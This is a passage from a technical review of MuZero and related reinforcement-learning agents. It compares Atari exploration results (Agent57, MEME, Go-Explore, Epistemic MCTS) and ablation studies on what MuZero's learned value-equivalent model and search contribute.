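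Episode limits can affect scores as much as sticky actions. MuZero's 2019 tests stopped each episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. Hafner and colleagues mention a maximum of 432,000 frames, which would let an agent that rarely loses a life keep scoring for two hours. If DreamerV3's tests used the longer limit, its scores in games where an agent can survive past 30 minutes aren't comparable with MuZero's from 2019.

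Ayoub and colleagues called MuZero "highly competitive" in 2020, and they were right about Atari. MuZero had the best median and mean scores at the largest budget, with about half of R2D2's data, and a clear lead at 200 million frames. The description fits less well today because LBC has a much higher mean at large budgets, and DreamerV3 scores somewhat higher at 200 million frames, though perhaps not higher than the best MuZero result.

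A descendant of MuZero still leads only at the smallest data budget, and its model is also trained to predict the next hidden state. This is close to the mixture of value and next-state targets that Ayoub and colleagues thought might do better than value targets alone. MuZero's original targets were not enough to make it competitive with so little data.

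## Atari games with rare rewards, and what added exploration changes

The 2019 MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues list these scores for the six, along with those of the model-free agents Ape-X and R2D2:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Ape-X | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,500 | 2,061 | 0 |
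| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,813 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 50 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,893 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −10,790 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

In every game except Private Eye, MuZero played at about the level of random button presses or worse. It scored 0 in Pitfall, which converts to a normalised score of 3% only because random play loses points there. Starting the tests from positions in expert human games didn't help much. MuZero then averaged 21 points in Venture, compared with 18 for random play and 936 for Ape-X.

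In the boat game, MuZero never reaches the treasure because it doesn't explore optimistically. This explanation fits the results in some of the six Atari games much better than in others.

### Late rewards in Skiing and Solaris

In Skiing, the player must ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. The only reward comes at the end, as a penalty proportional to the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*). An agent therefore gets a reward in every run, however it plays. The hard part is working out which of its many earlier moves made the penalty larger.

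MuZero's discount factor probably made this worse. MuZero makes about 15 decisions per second, and a penalty that is $T$ decisions away counts for only $0.997^T$ of its size. If the penalty grows in proportion to $T$, its discounted size is proportional to

$$T \times 0.997^{T}$$

This rises until $T$ is about 333, or 22 seconds, and falls after that. The scores appear to be in hundredths of a second, so even the best possible run, at −3,272, takes about 33 seconds. An agent with this discount factor therefore gains by taking longer. That would explain why MuZero and R2D2, which both use 0.997, scored about −30,000, far worse than random play.

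With a discount factor of 0.9999, the turning point is at about 11 minutes, so the agent benefits from finishing quickly. Badia and colleagues tried this factor in a version of R2D2, which scored −4,596. They write that it beat the human tester, although its score in their table is slightly lower than the tester's.

Rewards are not especially rare in Solaris either, since random play earns 1,236 points. Badia and colleagues count it, like Skiing, among the games in which an action's consequences appear late. They trained R2D2's network on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80 so that it could connect events further apart. With no improvement to its exploration, this version scored 52,501, more than four times the human tester's score.

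### Dithering that works in Venture

Rewards are rare in Venture, which Badia and colleagues group with Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye as games in which an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first positive reward. Yet Ape-X and R2D2 both beat the human tester in Venture and scored 2,000 or more in Montezuma's Revenge. Both explore with epsilon-greedy, the simplest form of dithering, and neither uses optimism or a novelty reward. More data can't fully explain Ape-X's advantage over MuZero, because Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames and MuZero used 20 billion.

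What sets their dithering apart is that they run many copies of the game at once, each with its own epsilon. A program that plays one of these copies is called an actor. With $L$ actors, numbered from $l = 0$ to $L-1$, the formula introduced with Ape-X is

$$\epsilon_l = \epsilon^{\,1+\alpha\, l/(L-1)}$$

Agent57, a later agent that uses the same formula, has 256 actors with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 8$. Epsilon is 0.4 for the most random actor, about 0.01 for one in the middle, and 0.00026 for the least random. The least random actor makes 200 decisions without a random one about 95% of the time, so it can follow the best route found so far almost to the end. Actors in the middle stray from the route once or twice on the way, and the most random ones spread out near the start. All the actors send their experience to the same store, so a discovery by one trains the network they all use.

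MuZero has no such spread, because all its games use the same temperature at any given stage of training. Its search also screens random actions before one is chosen, whereas an epsilon-greedy actor takes them unscreened.

This matters most before the agent receives its first reward, when every reward target in MuZero is zero. The value target is the search's estimate from ten steps later, multiplied by $0.997^{10} \approx 0.97$, so repeated training pushes any positive estimate towards zero. The model then has the same flat targets that made value-targeted regression uninformative, and its policy targets also contain little information. Ape-X and R2D2 have flat values at this stage too, but their random actions don't depend on the values.

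The scores don't prove that the type of dithering caused MuZero's failure in Venture, because the agents differ in other ways, including R2D2's memory of earlier screens, and DeepMind didn't test MuZero with a range of epsilons. They do show that an agent can beat the human tester there without optimism. In Pitfall, by contrast, Ape-X, R2D2 and MuZero all finished within a point of zero. Random play loses points in that game, so an agent that learns to avoid losses has a reason to stop exploring, like the boat player who avoids the small penalties.

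### Agent57 and its novelty reward

Agent57 came from DeepMind a few months after MuZero and was the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games. It is model-free and builds on R2D2. Its main addition is an intrinsic reward, which the agent pays itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward has two parts:

- The episodic part compares the current screen with those from earlier in the same episode and is large if nothing similar has come up yet. The memory for it starts empty in every episode, so the agent has a reason to pass through familiar rooms again on the way to new ones. A network that learns to predict the agent's actions encodes the screens for this comparison, which makes it focus on things the agent can influence.
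- The long-term part uses random network distillation, or RND. One network has random parameters that never change, and another learns to predict its output on the screens the agent has seen. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become common.

The agent multiplies the episodic part by a factor between 1 and 5, which depends on the long-term part. It then adds the result to the game's reward:

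$$r_j = r^{\text{game}} + \beta_j\, r^{\text{novelty}}$$

Agent57 trains 32 policies with different values of $\beta_j$, from 0 to 0.3, and different discount factors, from 0.99 to 0.9999. A controller picks one policy for each episode. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it picks based on recent scores plus a bonus for policies it has rarely used. The bonus is an upper confidence rule, so Agent57 uses some optimism, but only in choosing among the 32 policies.

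A novelty reward can also conflict with the game's own reward. Badia and colleagues demonstrate this in an empty room with a coin that is worth 1 point and ends the episode. An agent that maximises novelty has to avoid the coin and visit every other square. A single network had trouble learning the values of both kinds of behaviour, so Agent57 uses separate networks for the game's reward and the novelty reward. This change also raised the score in the Atari game Surround from the level of random play to almost the maximum.

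The paper's comparisons make it possible to tell the effect of novelty from that of the discount factors. One version of R2D2 has the controller and the range of discount factors but no novelty reward. A version of Never Give Up, Agent57's predecessor, has the novelty reward and separate networks but no controller:

| Game | Human tester | R2D2 with controller | Never Give Up with separate networks | Agent57 |
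|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 11,540 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 15,195 | 18,756 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,259 | 3,249 | 2,624 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 63,953 | 79,716 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 67,306 | 44,771 | 44,200 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,851 | −19,818 | −4,203 |

R2D2 with the controller beat the human tester in Venture, Solaris and Skiing, so an agent can beat the tester without directed exploration in half of the six games where MuZero failed. Novelty rewards were decisive in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where Never Give Up scored far above the human tester and R2D2 did not. Private Eye probably belongs with these two games, though even Never Give Up scored slightly below the human tester there.

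Agent57 needed a great deal of data for this. It passed the human tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to do so in Skiing, and it trained for 90 billion in all. Its lead in Skiing is also small, even though Badia and colleagues use a generous measure, the best average reached at any time during training. In the other games, added exploration did not always make Agent57 stronger than MuZero. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, MuZero scored 243,401 and Agent57 scored 63,994.

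### The same result with less data

MEME, the agent introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), outscored the human tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames. This is 2% of what MuZero used, so a lack of data can't explain MuZero's failures in these games. MEME keeps Agent57's novelty reward and family of policies but learns from each discovery more quickly.

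Agent57 computes its value targets with an old copy of its network, which it replaces every 1,500 updates. A rare reward therefore takes a long time to affect the values of the moves that led to it. MEME computes its targets with the current network and skips updates that would push an estimate too far from the old copy's. In tests on eight games, removing this change reduced performance the most. MEME also trains all 32 policies on every sequence of play, not just the policy that produced it.

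After 200 million frames, MEME's scores in Montezuma's Revenge (2,863), Pitfall (574) and Private Eye (64,145) were still below the human tester's. R2D2 with the controller had failed to master the same three games. After a billion frames, MEME scored above the human tester in all three, and its −3,273 in Skiing was one point short of perfect. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned their settings on eight games, including four of these six, so the results on those four may somewhat overstate how well the method would do on unfamiliar games.

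They also tried an approximate form of posterior sampling, in which the agent acts on one random variant of its network for a while. The benefit was marginal. They suspect that such a method adds little to a strong novelty reward and might do more without one.

### Going back to promising places

Go-Explore uses neither optimistic values nor a novelty reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trace the failures of earlier agents to two problems. An agent may lose track of promising places it once reached, and its random actions may keep it from getting back to them. Go-Explore works as follows:

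1. Shrink each screen to a coarse picture, and treat all screens with the same coarse picture as one cell.
2. Keep an archive of the cells reached so far, with the best route to each.
3. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, and restore the simulator to the saved state.
4. Take random actions from there, and add any new cells or better routes to the archive.
5. After many rounds, train a network on the best routes. It starts near the end of a route and moves the starting point back as it improves.

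The boat game shows how much returning helps. With 50 rows, a boat that starts from the top each time and presses at random opens the chest about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. But it can reach only 1,275 cells. Even if each round started from a randomly chosen cell in the archive, the boat would start from the furthest one on the diagonal at least once in 1,275 rounds on average, and a random press from there would be right half the time. It would reach the chest in fewer than 130,000 presses on average.

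The saved routes only work if the game responds the same way each time. The last step removes this weakness, since the network trains with sticky actions. The following scores are for MEME with and without sticky actions and for Go-Explore with them:

| Game | Human tester | MEME | MEME, sticky actions | Go-Explore, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 12,437 | 9,429 | 43,791 |
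| Pitfall | 6,464 | 46,735 | 7,821 | 6,954 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,860 | 2,583 | 2,281 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,799 | 100,775 | 95,756 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 28,176 | 28,386 | 19,671 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,273 | −3,306 | −3,660 |

MEME used a billion frames per game, while Go-Explore used 10 billion, or 20 billion in Solaris. The Pitfall result is the least reliable of these results. MEME averaged 7,821 there with sticky actions, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 16,816, so some runs must have scored very little.

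Go-Explore's results depend heavily on what counts as a new place. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells based on the room number and the character's position, plus the level and the keys in Montezuma's Revenge. The scores rose to 1,731,645 and 102,571, respectively. The Montezuma's Revenge score exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million, but the agent relied on human knowledge of what matters in the game. Even the version without such help saves and restores the simulator, which MuZero doesn't do. Kapturowski and colleagues also call shrinking the screen a trick highly specific to Atari.

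The method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) explores without these hand-made cells, by running a group of games in parallel with short bursts of random actions. When a game ends in failure, which may mean the loss of a single life, the method resets it to the state of the surviving game with the highest score. If several games are tied, it uses the one whose state is least familiar according to RND. Ties are common in games with rare rewards, so the choice usually depends on unfamiliarity. If every game fails at once, they all go back to an earlier state and try again.

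A second phase then trains a policy on the best routes, as in Go-Explore. Mhammedi and Cohan report by far the best results to date in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. They also report that the search needs about a tenth as much experience as agents with novelty rewards. In their view, training a policy to seek novelty is wasteful because the reward keeps changing as places become familiar. They contrast these Atari games with two-player games, where self-play keeps new strategies within an agent's reach.

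### Novelty without optimism

None of these agents explores the way UCRL-VTR does. UCRL-VTR is optimistic, so it stops trying an action once even the most favourable estimate of its value is too low, whereas a novelty reward encourages an agent to seek unfamiliar situations whether or not they could lead to points. In WideTree, where the second choice never affects the reward, an agent with a novelty reward would keep trying the second choices, as the agent with next-state targets did, while UCRL-VTR ignored them.

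Optimism is therefore the more efficient method in principle, but it needs a reliable estimate of how uncertain the agent's values are. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) says this uncertainty is hard to estimate and that using it has improved exploration only slightly. The survey adds that the two approaches can overlap when the uncertainty concerns the agent's model.

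The Atari scores therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Ayoub and colleagues drew from their theorem and small experiments. Undirected exploration has not been enough in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and probably Private Eye. Several kinds of directed exploration have been enough, but optimism about the value of the game is not one of them.

### A novelty reward for MuZero

All the agents above lack MuZero's learned model and search. The most direct way to encourage exploration in MuZero is to change its reward. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) describes a version that first trains without the game's reward. The RND error on the observed screen replaces the reward in MuZero's loss, and everything else can stay the same.

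The novelty reward also gives the model something to learn, because the reward targets are no longer zero everywhere. The value targets add up future novelty, so the model has to learn which actions lead to unfamiliar screens. The search can then plan several moves ahead to reach them. Unlike model-free agents, which maximise the novelty they have measured, this version of MuZero maximises the novelty its model predicts, and those predictions may be wrong where the model is wrong.

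The researchers found that RND needed less tuning in this setting than BYOL-Explore, another novelty reward. The agent explored less well when they computed the RND prediction from the dynamics function's output instead of the encoded screen.

### How Epistemic MCTS passes uncertainty up the tree

Oren and colleagues change the search instead. Epistemic MCTS keeps an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is because of missing data, and it carries these estimates back to the root along with the values. When a simulation adds a new edge to the tree, the search does the following:

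1. It estimates the variance of the predicted reward from how familiar the transition is, using either a count of past visits or RND.
2. It estimates the variance of the value at the end of the edge. An additional network output supplies this figure. It trains much like a value function, except that it adds up unfamiliarity along the way instead of reward.
3. It passes the variance back one step at a time. If $\nu_k$ is the simulation's total from step $k$ onwards, then
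$$\mathrm{Var}[\nu_k] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat r_k] + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}[\nu_{k+1}]$$
The discount factor appears squared because doubling a quantity quadruples its variance.
4. For every edge on the path, it updates $\sigma(s,a)$, the average standard deviation of all the simulations that have passed through it.

The search then selects actions by the score

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{N(s,a)}}$$

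where $n$ is the number of visits to the node and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the action. The last term is an ordinary search bonus that depends on simulated visits. The middle term is the optimistic part, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Suppose the agent steering the boat has learned the first nine moves along the diagonal but has never tried the tenth. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible variance for the unknown reward is 1. With Oren and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, the variance at the root is $0.995^{18} \approx 0.91$, which is a standard deviation of 0.96. With $\beta = 1$, this far outweighs the penalties of about 0.01 for the trip, so the boat goes right.

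Running 50 such simulations would leave $\sigma$ at 0.96. Treating them as independent evidence would mean dividing by $\sqrt{50}$, which gives 0.14. Oren and colleagues don't do this because all the simulations use the same network and may share the same mistake. Only real experience of the tenth move lowers the uncertainty. This corrects the feature of MuZero's search that made its own bonus useless for directed exploration.

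Oren and colleagues prove that a score of this kind is an upper bound on the optimal value with a chosen probability. For 95%, the proof requires $\beta \approx 4.5$. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true transitions and has to learn only the rewards. It doesn't cover MuZero, which learns its transition model, because an error in a predicted state also affects every later prediction. They propose treating everything after the first unfamiliar transition as maximally uncertain, but their experiments worked without this step.

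In the Deep Sea experiments, half of the training episodes used optimistic search and half used normal search. The normal search also supplied the policy targets, so the network didn't simply learn to imitate exploration. In the exploratory episodes, the agents used neither Dirichlet noise nor a learned prior. Even a little randomness can take an agent off the one correct route, and a prior learned from ordinary play would bias the search towards familiar actions.

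### Results in Deep Sea

Deep Sea is the standard name for the boat game. Oren and colleagues used a 40-by-40 grid, on which random pressing opens the chest once in about a trillion episodes. The table gives the average number of moves before the first visit to the chest, with the share of training runs that got there in brackets:

| Model for planning | Epistemic search | Uncertainty without search | Standard agent |
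|---|---|---|---|
| True rules (AlphaZero) | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) | – (0%) |
| Learned, MuZero-style | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) | – (0%) |
| Learned, predicts the real state | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) | – (0%) |

MuZero with epistemic search needed about 360 episodes of 40 moves. An ideal optimistic agent would need at most 40 episodes, but the method still avoids exponential growth in the number needed. None of the 20 standard MuZero runs reached the chest. They had only about 900 episodes each, but more would hardly have helped. Even the 5 billion decisions of a full Atari run would allow only 125 million episodes, about one nine-thousandth of what random pressing would need.

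The middle column is an ablation that tests how much search contributes. These agents use the additional network output to estimate uncertainty only for the currently available actions, then add it to the ordinary search values. They took about one and a half to two times as many moves to reach the chest as the full method. The real gap is probably wider, because the averages leave out runs that never reached the chest. Search seems to help with uncertainty as it does with values, by combining many predictions from further ahead.

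Epistemic search also coped with random rewards on a 50-by-50 grid. The chest was worth 1 on average and a decoy in the opposite corner 0, but both rewards varied so much that the agent had to visit each several times. This test included only the version with the true rules.

The result for the MuZero-style model has a serious limitation, because the agent used the true model of the environment to identify new transitions. While the search planned in hidden states, the true model followed the same actions and supplied the real states to a visit counter. The learned model still produced the plan, but the agent had exact information about where its experience ended, which isn't available to ordinary MuZero.

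The agent in the last row estimated novelty without the simulator, by applying RND to the states its model predicted. However, that model learned transitions from a loss that compared predicted states with real ones, whereas the agent that needed the simulator had a model trained on rewards, values and policies.

Epistemic search may also have improved the MuZero-style model indirectly. The training loss includes the error in the uncertainty output, so that error helps to train the transition model. Unlike the standard MuZero, the model therefore has to learn which actions lead towards untried moves, even in a part of the grid where all values are equal.

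### Writing programs in Subleq

In a harder test, AlphaZero had to write programs in Subleq, a programming language with a single instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. The agent wrote each program one number at a time, with 16 choices for each, and got a reward of 1 only when the program passed all its tests. There are about a trillion possible programs of up to ten numbers.

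The easier task was to output each positive input with its sign reversed, which takes a program of two numbers. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Because the language can only subtract, the shortest known program for this has six numbers, and there are about 17 million sequences of that length. AlphaZero with epistemic search found a correct program for the harder task after far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero.

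As with Go-Explore, the results depended on what counted as a new state. One version treated every different program as a new state. The other used only an example input and output before and after running the program, so it counted two programs that did the same thing as one state. This second version found the solution much sooner because it spent less time on changes that had no effect. AlphaZero has the true rules in this task, so the results apply to the search and not to a learned model.

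### What is missing at Atari scale

Oren and colleagues tested AlphaZero with epistemic search on MinAtar, a set of miniature versions of Atari games, and it did about as well as AlphaZero without it. They had not tuned $\beta$ for these games, and their novelty estimate treated any two different states as unrelated, which they call unsuitable. They didn't test the method on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or any other full Atari game.

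Scaling it up would take more than computing power. Agent57 can apply RND to every screen it sees, but beyond the root, MuZero's search has only hidden states. Hidden states trained on MuZero's targets may not distinguish a room the agent has never entered from a familiar one. Exploration was weaker when the RND predictions came from the dynamics function, which suggests that this difficulty is real. Training the model to also predict the next encoding or screen might solve it, but the model would then no longer learn from MuZero's original targets alone.

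## How much of the performance comes from the value-targeted model

The first reason the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives for MuZero's importance is that a model can be useful without predicting pixels. MuZero's scores establish this, but not that value targets are better than the alternatives, because DeepMind didn't compare versions of MuZero that differed only in the model's targets. Later experiments come close to such a comparison by removing the search, measuring the model's errors or changing what the model learns from.

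### DeepMind's own tests

On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with R2D2's Q-learning objective. They kept the network the same size and trained it for as long, but they gave it a single output for action values instead of separate policy and value outputs, and they removed the search. The resulting agent reached the same final score as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and scored far lower.

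This result makes it unlikely that MuZero's lead in this game comes from a larger network or longer training. But the change removed the model, its targets and the search at once. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the search made the difference, because its policy targets are a stronger learning signal than the biased and noisy targets of Q-learning.

"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" compares Ms. Pac-Man networks that trained with different numbers of simulations per move and were all tested with 50. Six simulations were enough to learn an effective policy, and networks that trained with more scored much higher. All of these networks had the same kind of value-trained model, so the test isolates the effect of the amount of search during training.

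A third test varied the search only after training. On all 57 Atari games, networks trained with 50 simulations played slightly better as the number rose to about 100, then levelled off and eventually got a little worse. They already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead. By the end of training, MuZero therefore hardly needed its model to choose moves in Atari. The model may still have been essential earlier, because every policy target came from a search that used it.

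None of these tests compares value targets with observation targets.

### What the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of MuZero's search: computing policy targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. They used eight tasks, with ten training runs for each:

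- the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- 9-by-9 Go
- three simulated control tasks, called Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid

The simplest agent looked one step ahead to compute its policy targets and took its moves straight from the policy network. In the table, an untrained network counts as 0% and full MuZero as 100%.

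| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Policy targets | 68.5% |
| Moves during training | 66.7% |
| Policy targets and moves during training | 90.3% |
| All three | 100% |

The two uses of search during training add 22 and 20 percentage points separately and 44 together, so their benefits are almost independent. Search in the final test adds only about 10 more and was crucial only in Acrobot and Go.

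Choosing training moves by search improves performance by giving the agent better experience, which makes the gain relevant to exploration. Acrobot and Hero, which both have sparse rewards, benefited more from choosing moves this way than from better policy targets. A planner without optimism can therefore lead an agent to more useful data, at least in tasks where the agent finds some reward to plan for.

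Deep search was rarely necessary. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the agents still learned reasonably strong policies in Sokoban and Go. In the final test, replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. The simulator more than doubled the score there at 625 simulations, but it also contains information that the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

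Hessel and colleagues removed deep search altogether. Their agent, Muesli, trains a five-step model much like MuZero's, but it uses the model only to look one step ahead. The predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next hidden state gives an estimate for each action. The difference between this estimate and the value of the current state is the action's advantage, which Muesli divides by its typical size. It then forms an improved policy,

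$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, \exp\big(\text{clip}(\text{advantage}(a), -1, 1)\big)$$

and trains the policy network towards it, alongside an ordinary policy-gradient update. Clipping limits how far one mistaken estimate can move the policy. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and advantages of −1, 0 and 6, the new probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Without clipping, the third action would get 99%.

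After 200 million frames per game, Muesli had a median score of 1,041% on the 57 Atari games, compared with 1,047% for the MuZero version of 2021. Both figures have a standard error of 40 points, from two training runs. The agents had similar networks, reused old data to the same extent and played with sticky actions. (This MuZero figure is also higher than DreamerV3's 830%.)

Deep search is therefore not necessary for MuZero's Atari scores at this budget, but it still helps in Go. On the 9-by-9 board, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while a comparable agent with tree search won more. Adding search to Muesli during the test games, but not during training, recovered part of the difference.

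Muesli still has a value-trained model, so its success isn't evidence against value targets. But Hessel and colleagues also gave such a model to the simpler agents they compared it with, and these scored much lower than Muesli on Atari. One of them, MPO, even had policy targets for its model, as Muesli did. A value-trained model is not enough for a high score without a good way to improve the policy with its predictions.

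### How far the model can be trusted

Jinke He and colleagues examined the model itself. They trained 30 MuZero agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 for 1 million steps on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They saved the networks at several points during training.

Their measure of accuracy starts from a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions. It compares the rewards these actions earn in the real environment with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicts:

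$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

The measure for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce. It leaves out the network's estimate of everything after the last step, so it tests the predicted transitions and rewards but not the value output.

Short predictions were almost perfect for the agents' own behaviour. The error grew with every further step, even though He and colleagues tested only as far ahead as the models had predicted in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not exactly value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

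In all three tasks that He and colleagues studied, the model's error tended to be larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. They tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions and Lunar Lander has four, so each had 256 sequences per state.

A model's errors on action sequences that no sensible agent would take may not matter much, so He et al. also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because if a model's predictions don't show that a policy is good, searching the model for longer won't find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn much the same reward within five steps.

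In their last experiments, He et al. tested whether a search could find good behaviour in the model without help from the policy network. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, for up to 16 moves in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They also ran the same search with the policy prior restored, and with the true simulator for comparison.

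| Task | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, but far worse than with the simulator | better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the policy network alone |

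This test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal search. In normal search, the value network usually estimates the remaining return after a few imagined steps, whereas here the model was used alone for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander after training on 10. With its normal search, MuZero clearly outperformed its policy network throughout training, but He et al. point out that the value network may account for some of that advantage.

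Besides saving time, the policy prior appears to protect the agent from the model's mistakes. In Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller along the paths explored by a search with the prior than by one without it. The prior provides this protection by favoring familiar actions, which also works against exploration.

### The model as a training signal

He et al. suggest that the model, despite its limits as a simulator, helps MuZero perform well mainly by giving it a more powerful network for representing values and policies than methods such as deep Q-learning have. They label this as speculation, and their experiments don't test it.

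Some earlier results fit the idea. Muesli uses its model to look only one step ahead, yet its median Atari score fell when Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict one step instead of five. Since Muesli can't use the extra steps to plan, predicting them presumably helped by training the layers that the model shares with the policy network.

The score fell further when the model kept all five steps but predicted only rewards and values, without policies. This is probably the most relevant ablation for value-targeted regression, which has no policy targets. The result is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' suggestion that a value-equivalent model needs to predict many quantities. At least in Muesli, a good part of the model's benefit comes from targets that UCRL-VTR doesn't use.

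Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, ran the most direct test of whether the model helps as a training signal. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games similar to Atari games, in which a program generates the levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played levels they had never seen. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible score, the median results were as follows:

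- A Q-learning agent with MuZero's network and replay system, and epsilon-greedy exploration, scored 0.36.
- The same agent scored 0.45 when it also learned a five-step value-equivalent model.
- MuZero, which also plans with its model, scored 0.50.

Learning the model therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of MuZero's lead over Q-learning here, and using it to plan and to improve the policy accounts for the rest. This is good evidence that value targets can be useful without optimistic exploration. It is consistent with the RiverSwim experiments, where value targets did badly with epsilon-greedy exploration, because the RiverSwim agents depended on the model to choose their actions, while a Q-learning agent can learn from rewards even if its model is poor.

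### What the hidden states keep

To find out what MuZero's hidden states hold in practice, researchers can train a decoder to turn them back into pictures.

Anand and colleagues did this for two Procgen games, without letting the decoder influence MuZero's training. In Chaser, the hidden state for the current screen recorded the precise position of the player's character, but that information was gone after five imagined steps. When reconstruction errors were allowed to shape the model, the hidden state retained the position for several steps. The character's position is surely relevant to the score, so its loss can't be explained as the model leaving out irrelevant detail. Anand and colleagues conclude that in complex, varied games it may be hard to learn even the task-relevant dynamics from rewards alone.

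Guei and colleagues compared decoded pictures in board games and Atari games. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, the small moving objects blurred first. The pictures followed the real game for five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted.

The Atari networks had a loss for matching the encoding of the next screen as well as the reconstruction loss, so their pictures probably make models that learn from MuZero's original targets look better than they are. Even so, the decoder for Breakout couldn't show the ball. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the average error, which is the usual complaint about models that learn to predict pixels. Anand and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for the pixel with the largest error.

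The difference between board games and Atari also appeared when the agents played. Larger searches helped Guei and colleagues' agents in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations per move made them play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. In Pong, which the agent had already mastered, the number of simulations made no difference.

This pattern helps reconcile He and colleagues' results with DeepMind's Go experiment, in which MuZero matched a program that used the true rules, even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. Board games have simple, exact dynamics and no small moving objects to lose track of. MuZero's Go search also used its policy prior and value network, which He and colleagues removed, and it had far more training. Because MuZero learned Go through self-play, its training games probably also covered more of the moves that a longer search would consider.

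The Go result therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate for moves to which the policy network gives low probability, since a search guided by the prior seldom visits them. Planning during play contributes much less in Atari than in Go, and the model seems to matter more there for its effect on training.

### Adding targets for the next state

Several groups kept MuZero's targets and added others that describe the next state. Anand and colleagues tried three kinds on Procgen, where MuZero alone had scored 0.50:

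- Reconstruction, in which the model has to reproduce the future screen, raised the score to 0.57.
- A contrastive loss, in which it has to tell the encoding of the true future screen from those of unrelated screens, raised it to 0.63.
- Self-prediction, in which it has to predict the network's own encoding of the future screen, raised it to 0.64.

Self-prediction improved on MuZero by 0.14, as much as MuZero improved on Q-learning. With the contrastive loss, MuZero also needed only a third of the data to reach its original final score. Both methods did better than predicting pixels, so these results support training MuZero without reconstructing the screen, but not without predicting the next state at all.

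The additional targets made almost no difference with only 10 training levels, but they helped a great deal with 100 or more. They didn't help with new goals on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, where agents trained on 10 tasks and then attempted others without further practice. MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time without reconstruction and 25.0% with it. Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may represent the training tasks too narrowly. They also suggest that exploration may be the bottleneck, because the agent has to discover what the new task rewards.

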